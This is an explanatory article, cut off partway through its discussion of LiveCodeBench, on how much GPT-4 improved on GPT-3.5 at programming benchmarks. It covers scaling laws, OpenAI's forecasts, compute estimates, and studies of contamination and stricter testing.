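# GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on programming tasks, and what flat benchmark scores say about the limits of scaling

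## The two models, the coding tests and what scaling means

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models made by the American company OpenAI. Large language models are programs that write text and computer code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. GPT-3.5 reached a wide public through the chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 scored well above GPT-3.5 on most programming tests. Many observers attributed the gain to scaling, which means improving a model by using more computation, more data and more parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts).

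Since then, the best scores on one coding benchmark after another have levelled off. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. Each time, some readers concluded that scaling was near its limit. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what the tests measure and what results the research on scaling gave reason to expect.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The name GPT-3.5 covers several models. At ChatGPT's launch, AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI used the name for a series of models trained on text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002 under the heading GPT-3.5. OpenAI wrote that it made ChatGPT by tuning a model from the series, which finished training in early 2022, for conversation. A published "GPT-3.5 score" can therefore belong to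 any of several models, and two such scores on the same test may differ only because different models were tested.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages. The first was pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text and code. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The vast majority of the pretraining data ended in September 2021. GPT-3.5 had nearly the same cutoff, so a programming problem first published in 2022 should, with rare exceptions, have been new to both models.

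Little else about how GPT-4 was made is public. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, its training compute and how the company assembled the data. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Outsiders can therefore only estimate GPT-4's training compute. Anyone can calculate the figure for GPT-3, the predecessor from 2020, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10^23 operations, or FLOP.

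Some later models, such as OpenAI's o3 (announced in December 2024), also go through reasoning training. This is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching checkable answers after long written reasoning. Developers can use more computation in this stage too, so coding scores could keep rising even if larger pretraining runs stopped helping. People who argue over the limits of scaling usually mean pretraining, and they can't settle that argument with a score that rose because of reasoning training.

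### Three tests of programming

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. For each problem, the model receives a function's name, its inputs and a brief description of the result, and must write the code. In one of the easiest, the function must add 1 to each number in a list, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4, and a correct answer can fit on one line. A computer then runs the function against unit tests, which compare its output with the right output. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and an answer counts only if it passes them all.

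Short problems can still be hard. Codex, the OpenAI model for which Chen and colleagues built the test, had a 90% chance of solving the add-one problem in a single try. It had a 17% chance of correctly writing a function that sums the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and a 0.5% chance of correctly writing one that unscrambles a string, given the code that scrambled it.

The usual score is the pass rate, or pass@1: the share of problems that a model solves with one submitted attempt. Chen and colleagues used a more general measure, pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. Drawing just k attempts gives a noisy figure. They therefore drew a larger number n for each problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

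pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the chance that a random pick contains only failures. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so a problem on which 50 of 200 attempts pass contributes 0.25. The number of attempts allowed greatly affects the score. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, a larger difference than that between many generations of models.

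LeetCode is a website where programmers practise for job interviews. OpenAI tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 41 easy, 80 medium and 45 hard problems from the site. Separate scores for each level show at which difficulty a model improved, which a single average over 164 short functions tends to hide.

Codeforces hosts timed programming contests and gives each contestant a rating that, like a chess rating, rises or falls with results against other rated players. To place its models on this scale, OpenAI took ten recent contests of about six problems each and allowed ten attempts per problem. It then adjusted the rating repeatedly until it settled, as if the model kept entering the same contest with the same result. OpenAI simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the ratings. In roughly half of the simulations, the model solved no problems and received a rating of zero, which lowers the averages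 and makes them a crude measure of weak contestants.

All three tests are vulnerable to contamination, which means that test problems or their solutions may be in a model's training data. A model trained on an answer can repeat it without being able to solve similar problems. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand to avoid this problem, because Codex was trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public store of code, which already hosted more than ten public collections of solutions to Codeforces problems. But HumanEval was then put online too, so later models could train on it.

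OpenAI checked for contamination by stripping spaces and symbols from each problem, picking three random 50-character snippets and searching the pretraining data for them. It found matches for 25% of HumanEval and for none of the LeetCode or Codeforces problems. OpenAI acknowledged that the check has limits. It misses problems that are worded slightly differently, and the search covered only the questions, not the answers. Finding no matches therefore rules out little more than verbatim copies of the questions.

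### What a scaling law describes

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its prediction error, called loss, is low when it gave a high probability to the token that did come next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in each of model size, amount of data and training compute, provided the other two are not limiting it. This means that each doubling of one of these factors reduces loss by the same proportion. Doubling the parameters reduced loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, reduced it by about 11%. The trend held over more than six orders of magnitude with no bend at the upper end, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

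Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is their estimate of the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended spending most new compute on bigger models. The new fits indicated that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of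 tests.

For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which together require a hundred times the compute, lower it to about 1.81. The total loss falls by only 6%, but the error above the floor falls by half. Diminishing returns have been part of the scaling laws from the start, so a small gain from a large increase in compute is no evidence that the law has broken down.

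*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the scaling law as a local empirical model, because different training conditions can give different slopes. The law did hold for GPT-4. OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close.

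All of this concerns prediction error. Test scores can change at a different rate, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a function takes 50 tokens and one wrong token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will produce a working function about once in 200 tries. At 99% per token it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. Each step cuts the error per token tenfold, but the first raises the score by 60 points and the second by 34, and any further improvement can add at most 5. Real code is more forgiving, since many different programs are correct. Still, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on HumanEval. Pass rates plotted against the logarithm of model size followed an S-curve, rising slowly at the bottom, steeply in the middle and slowly again towards the top.

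Scores on many tests do not follow a curve even that regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, fluctuated, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. The tasks mostly tested reading, common sense and general reasoning, so the 39% is not an estimate for coding benchmarks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods may reduce some of the irregularity. The link between loss and ability looks tighter when the pretraining data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews a finding that, under this condition, loss corresponds to capability across changes of size and design. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the pretraining data stayed the same between GPT-3.5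 and GPT-4.

### The gain, its cause, and flat scores

Whether GPT-4 improved greatly on GPT-3.5 and whether scale caused the improvement are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Anyone with access to both models could answer the first by giving them the same fresh problems. The second is much harder to answer, because OpenAI may have changed the data, the design and the training methods along with the compute.

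Codex shows that further training on code can raise coding scores without a larger model. A general GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each. Codex, which had the same number of parameters, solved 28.8% after Chen and colleagues trained it further on 100 billion tokens of code. The extra training used some compute, but the training data made most of the difference. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 on more or better code than GPT-3.5, that could explain part of its lead on coding tests.

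A flat score is just as easy to misread, and it has at least four possible causes. The best models may already solve nearly every problem in the test, as has happened with HumanEval. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives HumanEval as an example of a benchmark that no longer separates the top models. The test may also have wrong answer keys or unfair checks that reject good solutions and hold every honest score below 100%. The models may have stopped improving, which is the only one of the four causes that could point to a limit of scaling. Or someone may have selected the data, for instance by charting a leaderboard that leaves out the strongest models, or by picking a period in which no major model came out.

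## What OpenAI measured when it released GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published coding scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, LeetCode and Codeforces. GPT-4 scored higher on all three.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 problems) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode, easy (41 problems) | 12 solved (29.3%) | 31 solved (75.6%) |
| LeetCode, medium (80 problems) | 8 solved (10.0%) | 21 solved (26.3%) |
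| LeetCode, hard (45 problems) | 0 solved | 3 solved (6.7%) |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below the 5th percentile) | 392 (below the 5th percentile) |

The rows do not all compare the same versions of the models. For LeetCode and Codeforces, OpenAI tested GPT-4 after reinforcement learning from human feedback and compared it with a standard ChatGPT snapshot of GPT-3.5. For HumanEval, it used the base GPT-4, which had only been pretrained, and did not state which GPT-3.5 model scored 48.1%.

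### How large the gain was

On HumanEval, GPT-4 scored 18.9 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5, which is about 31 more problems out of 164. The failure rate fell by a little more than a third, from 51.9% to 33.0%. The odds of success, meaning the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing it, rose from 0.93 to 2.03, or about 2.2 times as high. Percentage points are easy to understand, but a model near the top of any test has few left to gain. Going from 98% to 99% adds only one point, even though it halves the failures. Odds allow a fairer comparison between gains that start from different levels.

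With only 164 problems, some of the gap could be luck in the choice of problems. The usual yardstick is the standard error, which estimates how far a result would typically move if someone drew a fresh set of similar problems. For the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ on n problems each, it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With 0.481, 0.670 and 164, this gives a standard error of 5.4 points. The 18.9-point gap is about 3.5 times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its exact size is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 29 points. The formula assumes the two scores came from separate sets of problems. Both models were tested on the same set, which normally makes a comparison more precise, so the true range is probably narrower.

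On LeetCode, GPT-3.5 solved 20 of the 166 problems (12%) and GPT-4 solved 55 (33%). The 21-point gain is close to the one on HumanEval, but it looks far bigger as a multiple, because the number of solved problems nearly tripled and the odds of success rose by a factor of 3.6. The difference between the two solve rates is about 4.7 standard errors.

That total depends on the mix of problems. GPT-4 gained 46 percentage points on the easy ones, 16 on the medium ones and 7 on the hard ones. Its lead on the hard problems, three solved to none, could even be luck. If the models were equally good and each of the three successes was equally likely to come from either, all three would come from GPT-4 about one time in eight.

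GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3.5 by roughly one LeetCode difficulty level. It solved 26% of the medium problems, compared with the 29% of easy problems that GPT-3.5 had solved. It solved 7% of the hard problems, compared with GPT-3.5's 10% of the medium ones.

GPT-4's Codeforces rating was 132 points higher than GPT-3.5's, but both models were below the 5th percentile of contestants. A 132-point lead is a real advantage in chess, where the stronger player can expect about 68% of the points in a match. But about half of the simulated contests count as zeros, and a model gets no credit for coming closer to solving contest problems until it solves one. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 reached a rating of about 1000 in its best single contest and GPT-4 about 1300.

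Both models scored near the bottom of the Codeforces scale, where progress is as hard to detect as it is near the top. Judged only by Codeforces percentile, performance seemed in March 2023 to have plateaued between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but later models climbed the same scale quickly once developers trained them to reason.

### What contamination did to the HumanEval score

OpenAI's search for copied test questions flagged a quarter of HumanEval. OpenAI reported in an appendix that GPT-4 scored 65.58% on the remaining problems, 1.4 points below its score on the whole benchmark. This implies that GPT-4 solved about 71% of the flagged problems.

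The difference of five or six points between flagged and clean problems may not come from memorised answers. The flagged problems may be easier, and on other tests GPT-4 did worse on the flagged questions. In the multiple-choice part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, it answered 64% of the flagged questions correctly and 84% of the clean ones.

OpenAI gave no score for GPT-3.5 on the clean problems, so outsiders cannot compare the two models on those alone. But GPT-4's 65.6% on the clean problems is still 17.5 points higher than GPT-3.5's 48.1% on the full set, so copies that OpenAI's search could find explain little of the gain. To rule out copies the search would miss, the models must be tested on problems written after their training data ended, which outside researchers soon tried.

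### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding ability

OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's loss and its pass rate on HumanEval. These predictions are the best public evidence that scale improved the model's coding.

For the loss, OpenAI used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and c is the floor. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their loss on OpenAI's own code, fitted a, b and c to the results, and then put GPT-4's compute into the formula. In its chart, OpenAI expressed compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so C equals 1 for GPT-4 and the predicted loss is a + c.

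OpenAI made this prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from the run, so it could not have fitted the curve to the result. It chose to predict loss because loss is less noisy than other measures across different amounts of compute. But a model with a low loss on code can still write programs that fail.

The HumanEval forecast came closer to what a programmer would care about. OpenAI fitted it to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using this relationship:

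−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α · C^(−k)

E_P stands for the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The measured quantity is the average logarithm of the model's pass rate on each problem, with the sign reversed. It is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as the pass rates fall. Under the formula, it shrinks by the same proportion each time compute grows tenfold.

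As an invented example, suppose the quantity is 4 for a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 2%, and that k is 0.3, so that ten times the compute halves the quantity. The first two tenfold increases raise the typical pass rate to 13% and then 37%, and a third, which reaches GPT-4's compute, raises it to 61%. Two more would raise it to 78% and 88%. The last three increases add 24, 17 and 10 points, so the gains shrink even though the law holds exactly throughout.

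*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a very similar formula, written in terms of model size instead of compute. The derivation starts from the chance of producing a correct answer, which is the product of the chances of getting each of its tokens right. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If, as the model grows, every token's loss falls towards zero at the same rate, the sum falls at that rate too. The derivation also assumes that one correct answer is much more likely than all the others. This assumption fits programming poorly, because many different programs can pass the same tests, so the argument makes the formula plausible but doesn't prove it.

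OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rates on a group of problems, which is also narrower than predicting its headline score of 67.0%. An average of logarithms gives great weight to problems that a model almost never solves, so a good forecast of it does not translate directly into a headline score. For example, if two problems have pass rates of 90% and 1%, their ordinary average is 45.5%, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 9.5%.

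The formula also fails for any problem that a model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The published chart covers the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other buckets did almost as well, and that the main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

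OpenAI did not give the size of that miss, and it may have been small in practical terms. When pass rates are close to 100%, their logarithms are close to zero, so a slight shortfall looks large in proportion. If a model was predicted to score 99% and scored 97%, the logarithm of its pass rate would be about three times the predicted value.

The missing 15 problems limit the forecast more seriously. OpenAI supposed that the same relationship would hold for them, but could not test this with its method because the small models solved them too rarely to measure. These are the problems where a larger model might show an ability that smaller ones lack. Because the method relies on small models' successes, it can forecast how reliable a larger model will become at things they already do occasionally, but it is much less useful for forecasting things they never do.

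OpenAI did not treat every skill as predictable. It gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest that collected cases in which larger models did worse. Performance on the task had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of measure to MATH, a set of mathematics problems. It fits curves for the negative logarithm of the pass rate and checks them by predicting the result of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less. The constants in its formulas vary with the number of attempts allowed per problem, so a forecast for one attempt does not carry over directly to a hundred. One of the formulas also contains a fixed term that remains however good the model's predictions become. OpenAI's HumanEval formula has no such term, so it implies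 that enough compute would take the pass rate to 100%, which cannot be right for a benchmark with faulty tests.

### How much compute each model used

The forecasts relate coding performance to compute among models that OpenAI trained in the same way. GPT-3.5 was an earlier model with its own training run. Judging how much of the gap between it and GPT-4 came from scale first requires outside estimates of both models' training compute.

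Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the training run. Its database table *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% range of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and an estimate of about 2.6 × 10^24 for GPT-3.5. On these central estimates, GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.5, which had used about eight times as much as GPT-3.

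The GPT-4 figure is calculated by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the run achieved, and the training time. The database lists 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each capable of up to 312 trillion operations per second. Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the top speed. At those rates, the chips would need about 62 to 104 days to reach 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The arithmetic is sound, but the hardware and training time come from secondhand reports that OpenAI has not confirmed.

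GPT-3.5 is harder still to pin down, because even its number of parameters is unconfirmed. *Compute-intensive models* notes that a Microsoft paper gave the figure as 175 billion, but that its authors reportedly withdrew the paper because they did not actually know. Both entries are labeled "Speculative". Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database's methods, gives that label a 90% range of about 31 times in either direction. The range for GPT-4 is much narrower, and would put the ratio between the two models anywhere from 3 to 17 if the GPT-3.5 figure were exactly right. Because that figure is also a guess, eightfold is only a rough central value.

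### How much of the gain came from scale

OpenAI's HumanEval curve suggests a way to divide the gain between scale and the other changes OpenAI made. The effect of scale would be the difference between GPT-4 and a hypothetical model built the same way but with only GPT-3.5's compute. The difference between that hypothetical model and GPT-3.5 would be the effect of the other changes.

The imaginary model's score depends on the exponent k, which OpenAI's report doesn't give, but we can try several values. If k is 0.1, an eightfold cut in compute lowers GPT-4's score from 67% to 61%, so scale accounts for only 6 points of the 18.9-point gain. If k is 0.2, the score falls to 54% and scale accounts for about 13 points. If k is 0.29, it falls to 48%, the same as GPT-3.5, and scale accounts for the whole gain. These estimates are crude because they apply a law about averaged logarithms to an ordinary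 average and assume the eightfold ratio is accurate. They do show that a modest exponent would be enough for scale to explain the whole gain, and that a smaller one would leave most of it to other causes.

OpenAI certainly made other changes. TechPowerUp's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Claims to Outperform Humans in Certain Academic Benchmarks* reproduces part of OpenAI's launch announcement, which described GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of a training system the company had rebuilt from scratch. OpenAI wrote that it then fixed some bugs and improved its theoretical foundations before training GPT-4. If those bugs had held GPT-3.5 back, some of the gain came from fixing them, which can improve a model without using more compute.

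The training data may have changed as well. OpenAI added problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K, to GPT-4's pretraining data to improve its mathematical reasoning. It described no similar step for programming, and said it did no specific training for the exams it reported, which included LeetCode and Codeforces. But the credits list 17 people under "Code capability", so OpenAI clearly worked on coding specifically. It did not disclose how much code either model saw, or how carefully it selected that code. Because both models' data ended at about the same date, GPT-4 could not have gained much from newer code, but it could have trained on more of the code that already existed.

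Changes after pretraining can explain less, at least on HumanEval, because the 67.0% is the base model's score. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI used, the base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. However, none of those exams tested programming, and the LeetCode and Codeforces scores are from the finished model, so learning to follow instructions may have raised them.

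Models trained with similar amounts of compute can score very differently. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP according to *Compute-intensive models*, nearly the same as the estimate for GPT-3.5. In the results OpenAI collected, PaLM scored 26.2% on HumanEval, 22 points below GPT-3.5. If the GPT-3.5 estimate is anywhere near right, differences in data and training produced a wider gap between PaLM and GPT-3.5 than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

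In June 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which it made by training a partly trained general model on 6 trillion more tokens, 60% of them source code. *Compute-intensive models* puts its total training compute at about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, half the estimate for GPT-3.5 and a sixteenth of the one for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported performance on coding tasks comparable to GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Its success means that GPT-4's coding scores can be reached with much less compute than GPT-4 used, but DeepSeek had the benefit of another year of research, so OpenAI could not necessarily have done the same in 2022.

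GPT-3.5 could also do much better without any new training. OpenAI listed a HumanEval score of 65.8% for GPT-3.5 combined with CodeT, a method in which the model writes many candidate programs and its own tests, then uses the tests to choose a program. That is 17.7 points above GPT-3.5's plain score and only 1.2 below GPT-4's. The two models were still not equally capable, since CodeT needs much more computation for each answer and GPT-4 would presumably have gained from it too. But GPT-3.5 could often write a correct program, just not reliably on the first try, so some of GPT-4's lead on HumanEval may have been greater reliability on problems that GPT-3.5 could already solve some of the time.

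One piece of evidence that scale mattered is how broadly GPT-4 improved. OpenAI reported that its score rose from 70.0% to 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 85.5% to 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.7 on MMLU and 3.4 on HellaSwag, compared with 2.2 on HumanEval, the coding test. If extra training on code had been the main cause, we would expect the odds to have risen most on HumanEval, but they rose least there. More compute would improve many skills at once, but so would fixing bugs in the training system.

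The other is how closely scores follow compute across different developers' models. Epoch AI notes that compute predicts benchmark scores less well when the data or training methods differ, but the two are still correlated. It tested how well benchmark scores alone could be used to estimate compute, using language models whose compute was known. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. An eightfold difference is well outside the typical error, so compute likely produced a good part of GPT-4's lead. But Epoch AI only tested models that were at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family of 2024. Models from 2022 could differ much more in how well they scored for the same compute, as PaLM and GPT-3.5 apparently did.

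## Whether the gain held on new problems and stricter tests

OpenAI chose the problems, prompts and model versions behind its launch scores. Over the following year, some outside researchers tested the models on problems published after their training data ended, some graded HumanEval answers more strictly, and some changed only how they asked for the code. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on nearly every test, but the size of its lead varied widely.

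### Contest problems from before and after the cutoff

Doubts about GPT-4's scores arose almost immediately. In March 2023, the programmer Horace He reported that, among the easiest Codeforces problems, GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the problems' age made no difference, all ten solved problems would be old ones by chance only about once in 185,000 times. Luck can't explain that, but the recent problems might have been harder. The test also covered only GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 might have shown the same drop.

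Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, followed this up by testing both models on thousands of problems. They treated the training cutoff as a natural experiment. Codeforces has published problems steadily since 2010, and the training data of both models ended in September 2021. A model can only have memorised problems published before that date, so memorisation should make its results drop on later problems.

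Roberts and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on about 8,000 Codeforces problems, 1,378 of them published after the models' training cutoff. Each model wrote one program per problem, and the researchers recorded the share of the site's tests that each program passed.

| Codeforces problems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 27% | 37% | 10 points |
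| After the cutoff | 13% | 16% | 3 points |

Both models did much worse on new problems, and the gap between them shrank by seven points. Some narrowing is expected, because a gap in points tends to shrink as both scores approach zero. On old problems, GPT-4's odds of passing a test were about 1.6 times those of GPT-3.5. If that ratio had held on new problems, GPT-4 would have passed 19% of the tests, six points more than GPT-3.5. It passed 16%, and the ratio fell to about 1.3. The lower scores therefore explain a little over half of the narrowing, and the rest is a loss of GPT-4's relative advantage.

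To find out whether memorisation caused the drop, Roberts and colleagues counted how often public repositories on GitHub mentioned each problem's title or number. They then fitted a regression to the problems from before the cutoff and another to those from after it. In essence, it has this form:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ · log(difficulty) + β₂ · log(GitHub mentions)

Here p is the chance that the model's program passes a test, and difficulty is the site's own rating. The coefficient β₂ measures whether a model does better on widely copied problems than on obscure ones of equal difficulty. Raising e to the power β₂ gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of passing are multiplied when mentions increase about 2.7 times. A ratio of 1 means mentions make no difference.

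A link between mentions and success could come from memorisation, but popular problems may also be easier in ways that the rating misses. The link should disappear after the cutoff if it is due to memorisation, and persist if popular problems are easier.

For GPT-4, the link between a problem's number of mentions and the odds of passing it disappeared after the cutoff, with the odds ratio falling from 1.044 to 1.000. On old problems, GPT-4's odds of passing were about 35% higher for a problem with a thousand mentions than for one with a single mention. For GPT-3.5, the ratio fell from 1.023 to 1.014, and the two confidence intervals overlap, so the change is much less clear. Roberts and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had memorised problems. If it had memorised more than GPT-3.5, old problems exaggerate its lead over GPT-3.5.

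The study's regression treats every test as a separate trial, although a program that passes one of a problem's tests is more likely to pass the others. The published intervals are therefore too narrow, and the contrast between the two models is less certain than it looks.

Roberts and colleagues used a chi-squared test to check whether newer problems differed in topic or difficulty, and reported no significant change. But their statistic for difficulty, 0.073 across four groups, is suspiciously small, since chance alone would usually give a value of around 3 even if the mix had not changed. They most likely ran the test on proportions instead of counts, which would hide a real shift. On counts, with 1,378 problems, the figure would be about 100, and a shift in difficulty would be hard to deny. Their regression controls for difficulty, so its result for GitHub mentions can still hold. The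 raw fall from 37% to 16% is not adjusted for difficulty, so memorisation may explain only part of it.

The measure is also lenient, because a wrong program can earn credit. On an easy problem about switching on four coloured lamps, GPT-3.5's program used the wrong rule but still passed 47% of the tests. Lucky passes probably make up part of both models' scores on new problems. Without them, the ratio of GPT-4's score to GPT-3.5's might be higher than 16 to 13.

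The study's other source was Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The models had to give the final number without writing any code. Both solved some of the 765 older puzzles, and GPT-4 did better on those mentioned more often on GitHub. Neither solved any of the 72 newer ones. The scores on the older puzzles seem to depend heavily on recall, but the zeros on the newer ones can't be used to compare the models' programming ability, because the task was too hard for both.

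### New problems on LeetCode

Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4, reported a more favourable result for the model, also in March 2023. For *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, they collected 100 LeetCode problems posted after 8 October 2022, when GPT-4's pretraining was over. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4 solved 38 and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, solved 19. With five attempts, they solved 53 and 36.

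GPT-4's one-attempt lead of 19 points is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. It is also close to the 21-point lead in OpenAI's own LeetCode test, though the two sets have different mixes of easy, medium and hard problems. At their success rates on the new problems of each difficulty, text-davinci-003 would have solved 20% of a set with OpenAI's mix and GPT-4 would have solved 39%. OpenAI reported 12% and 33%. After this adjustment, both models did better on the new problems than in OpenAI's test, and there is no sign that memorisation produced GPT-4's lead.

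Some readers objected that problems newly posted on LeetCode are not always new. Users submit questions from job interviews, and these may have circulated online for years. Earlier copies in the training data could have raised both models' scores, but they would explain the gap only if GPT-4 had trained on many more of them than text-davinci-003 had, or memorized them much better.

Old LeetCode problems inflate both models' scores. *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant* (2023) tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on problems from 2016 to 2020 and on problems from 2022. With five attempts, ChatGPT solved 26 of 40 hard problems in the older set. In the 2022 set, it solved 33 of 40 easy problems but only two hard ones. Similarly, in *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code* (2024), GPT-4 solved every problem from before September 2021 within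 five attempts, but significantly fewer of the later ones.

A third LeetCode study, *Unmasking the giant* (2023), separated problems that the models had probably trained on from those they had not. GPT-4 generalized significantly better to unfamiliar problems than the earlier ChatGPT model, although the earlier model still solved some problems that GPT-4 failed.

GPT-4 kept its lead over GPT-3.5 on new LeetCode problems but had almost no lead on new Codeforces problems, probably because the Codeforces problems were harder. A test separates two models best when one can solve its problems and the other narrowly can't. Many LeetCode problems were in that range in 2023, but most Codeforces problems were too hard for both models, so even a large difference in ability could produce only a small difference in score.

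### More tests for the same problems

Using new problems guards against memorisation, but weak tests can also inflate scores. HumanEval accepts any program that passes a handful of tests, including some that are wrong.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found a faulty ChatGPT program that passed HumanEval's tests. The task was to return the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. The program sorted the elements correctly, but its last line converted them to a Python set, a data type that doesn't keep its contents in order. With HumanEval's test inputs, the numbers happened to come out in the right order anyway.

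To catch such errors, Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but an average of 764 tests for each, about 80 times as many as the original. They had ChatGPT write around 30 varied inputs per problem. They then used software to alter these at random, for instance by changing a number by one or repeating an item in a list, until they had about a thousand more. For each input, they compared the output of the model's program with that of a correct reference solution.

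This only works if the reference solutions are correct, and 18 of HumanEval's were not. The one for checking dates, for example, rejected 31 December because it was missing a pair of brackets. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions. They also added explicit rules about valid inputs to 83 problems, so that no program would fail because of an invalid input.

GPT-4 passed the original HumanEval tests on 145 problems (88.4%) and ChatGPT on 120 (73.2%). On the stricter HumanEval+ tests, those numbers fell to 125 (76.2%) and 104 (63.4%). For both models, about one in seven of the programs that HumanEval had accepted was wrong. GPT-4's lead fell from 25 problems to 21.

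Weak tests had therefore inflated the scores of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but had not created the gap between them. A smaller gap might not have survived stricter tests. WizardCoder and Phind, two open models built on Meta's Code Llama, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but scored higher than it on HumanEval+.

Adding tests does not reduce contamination, because the problems are the same ones that had been public since 2021. A benchmark needs new problems and thorough tests to address both weaknesses.

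### A benchmark with dated problems

For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, mainly on LeetCode and the Japanese site AtCoder. Each problem is dated by its contest, so testers can score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff. The problems have 17 tests each on average. Jain and colleagues left out the hardest problems, including most of those from Codeforces, because nearly all models would fail them and the results would do little to distinguish the models.

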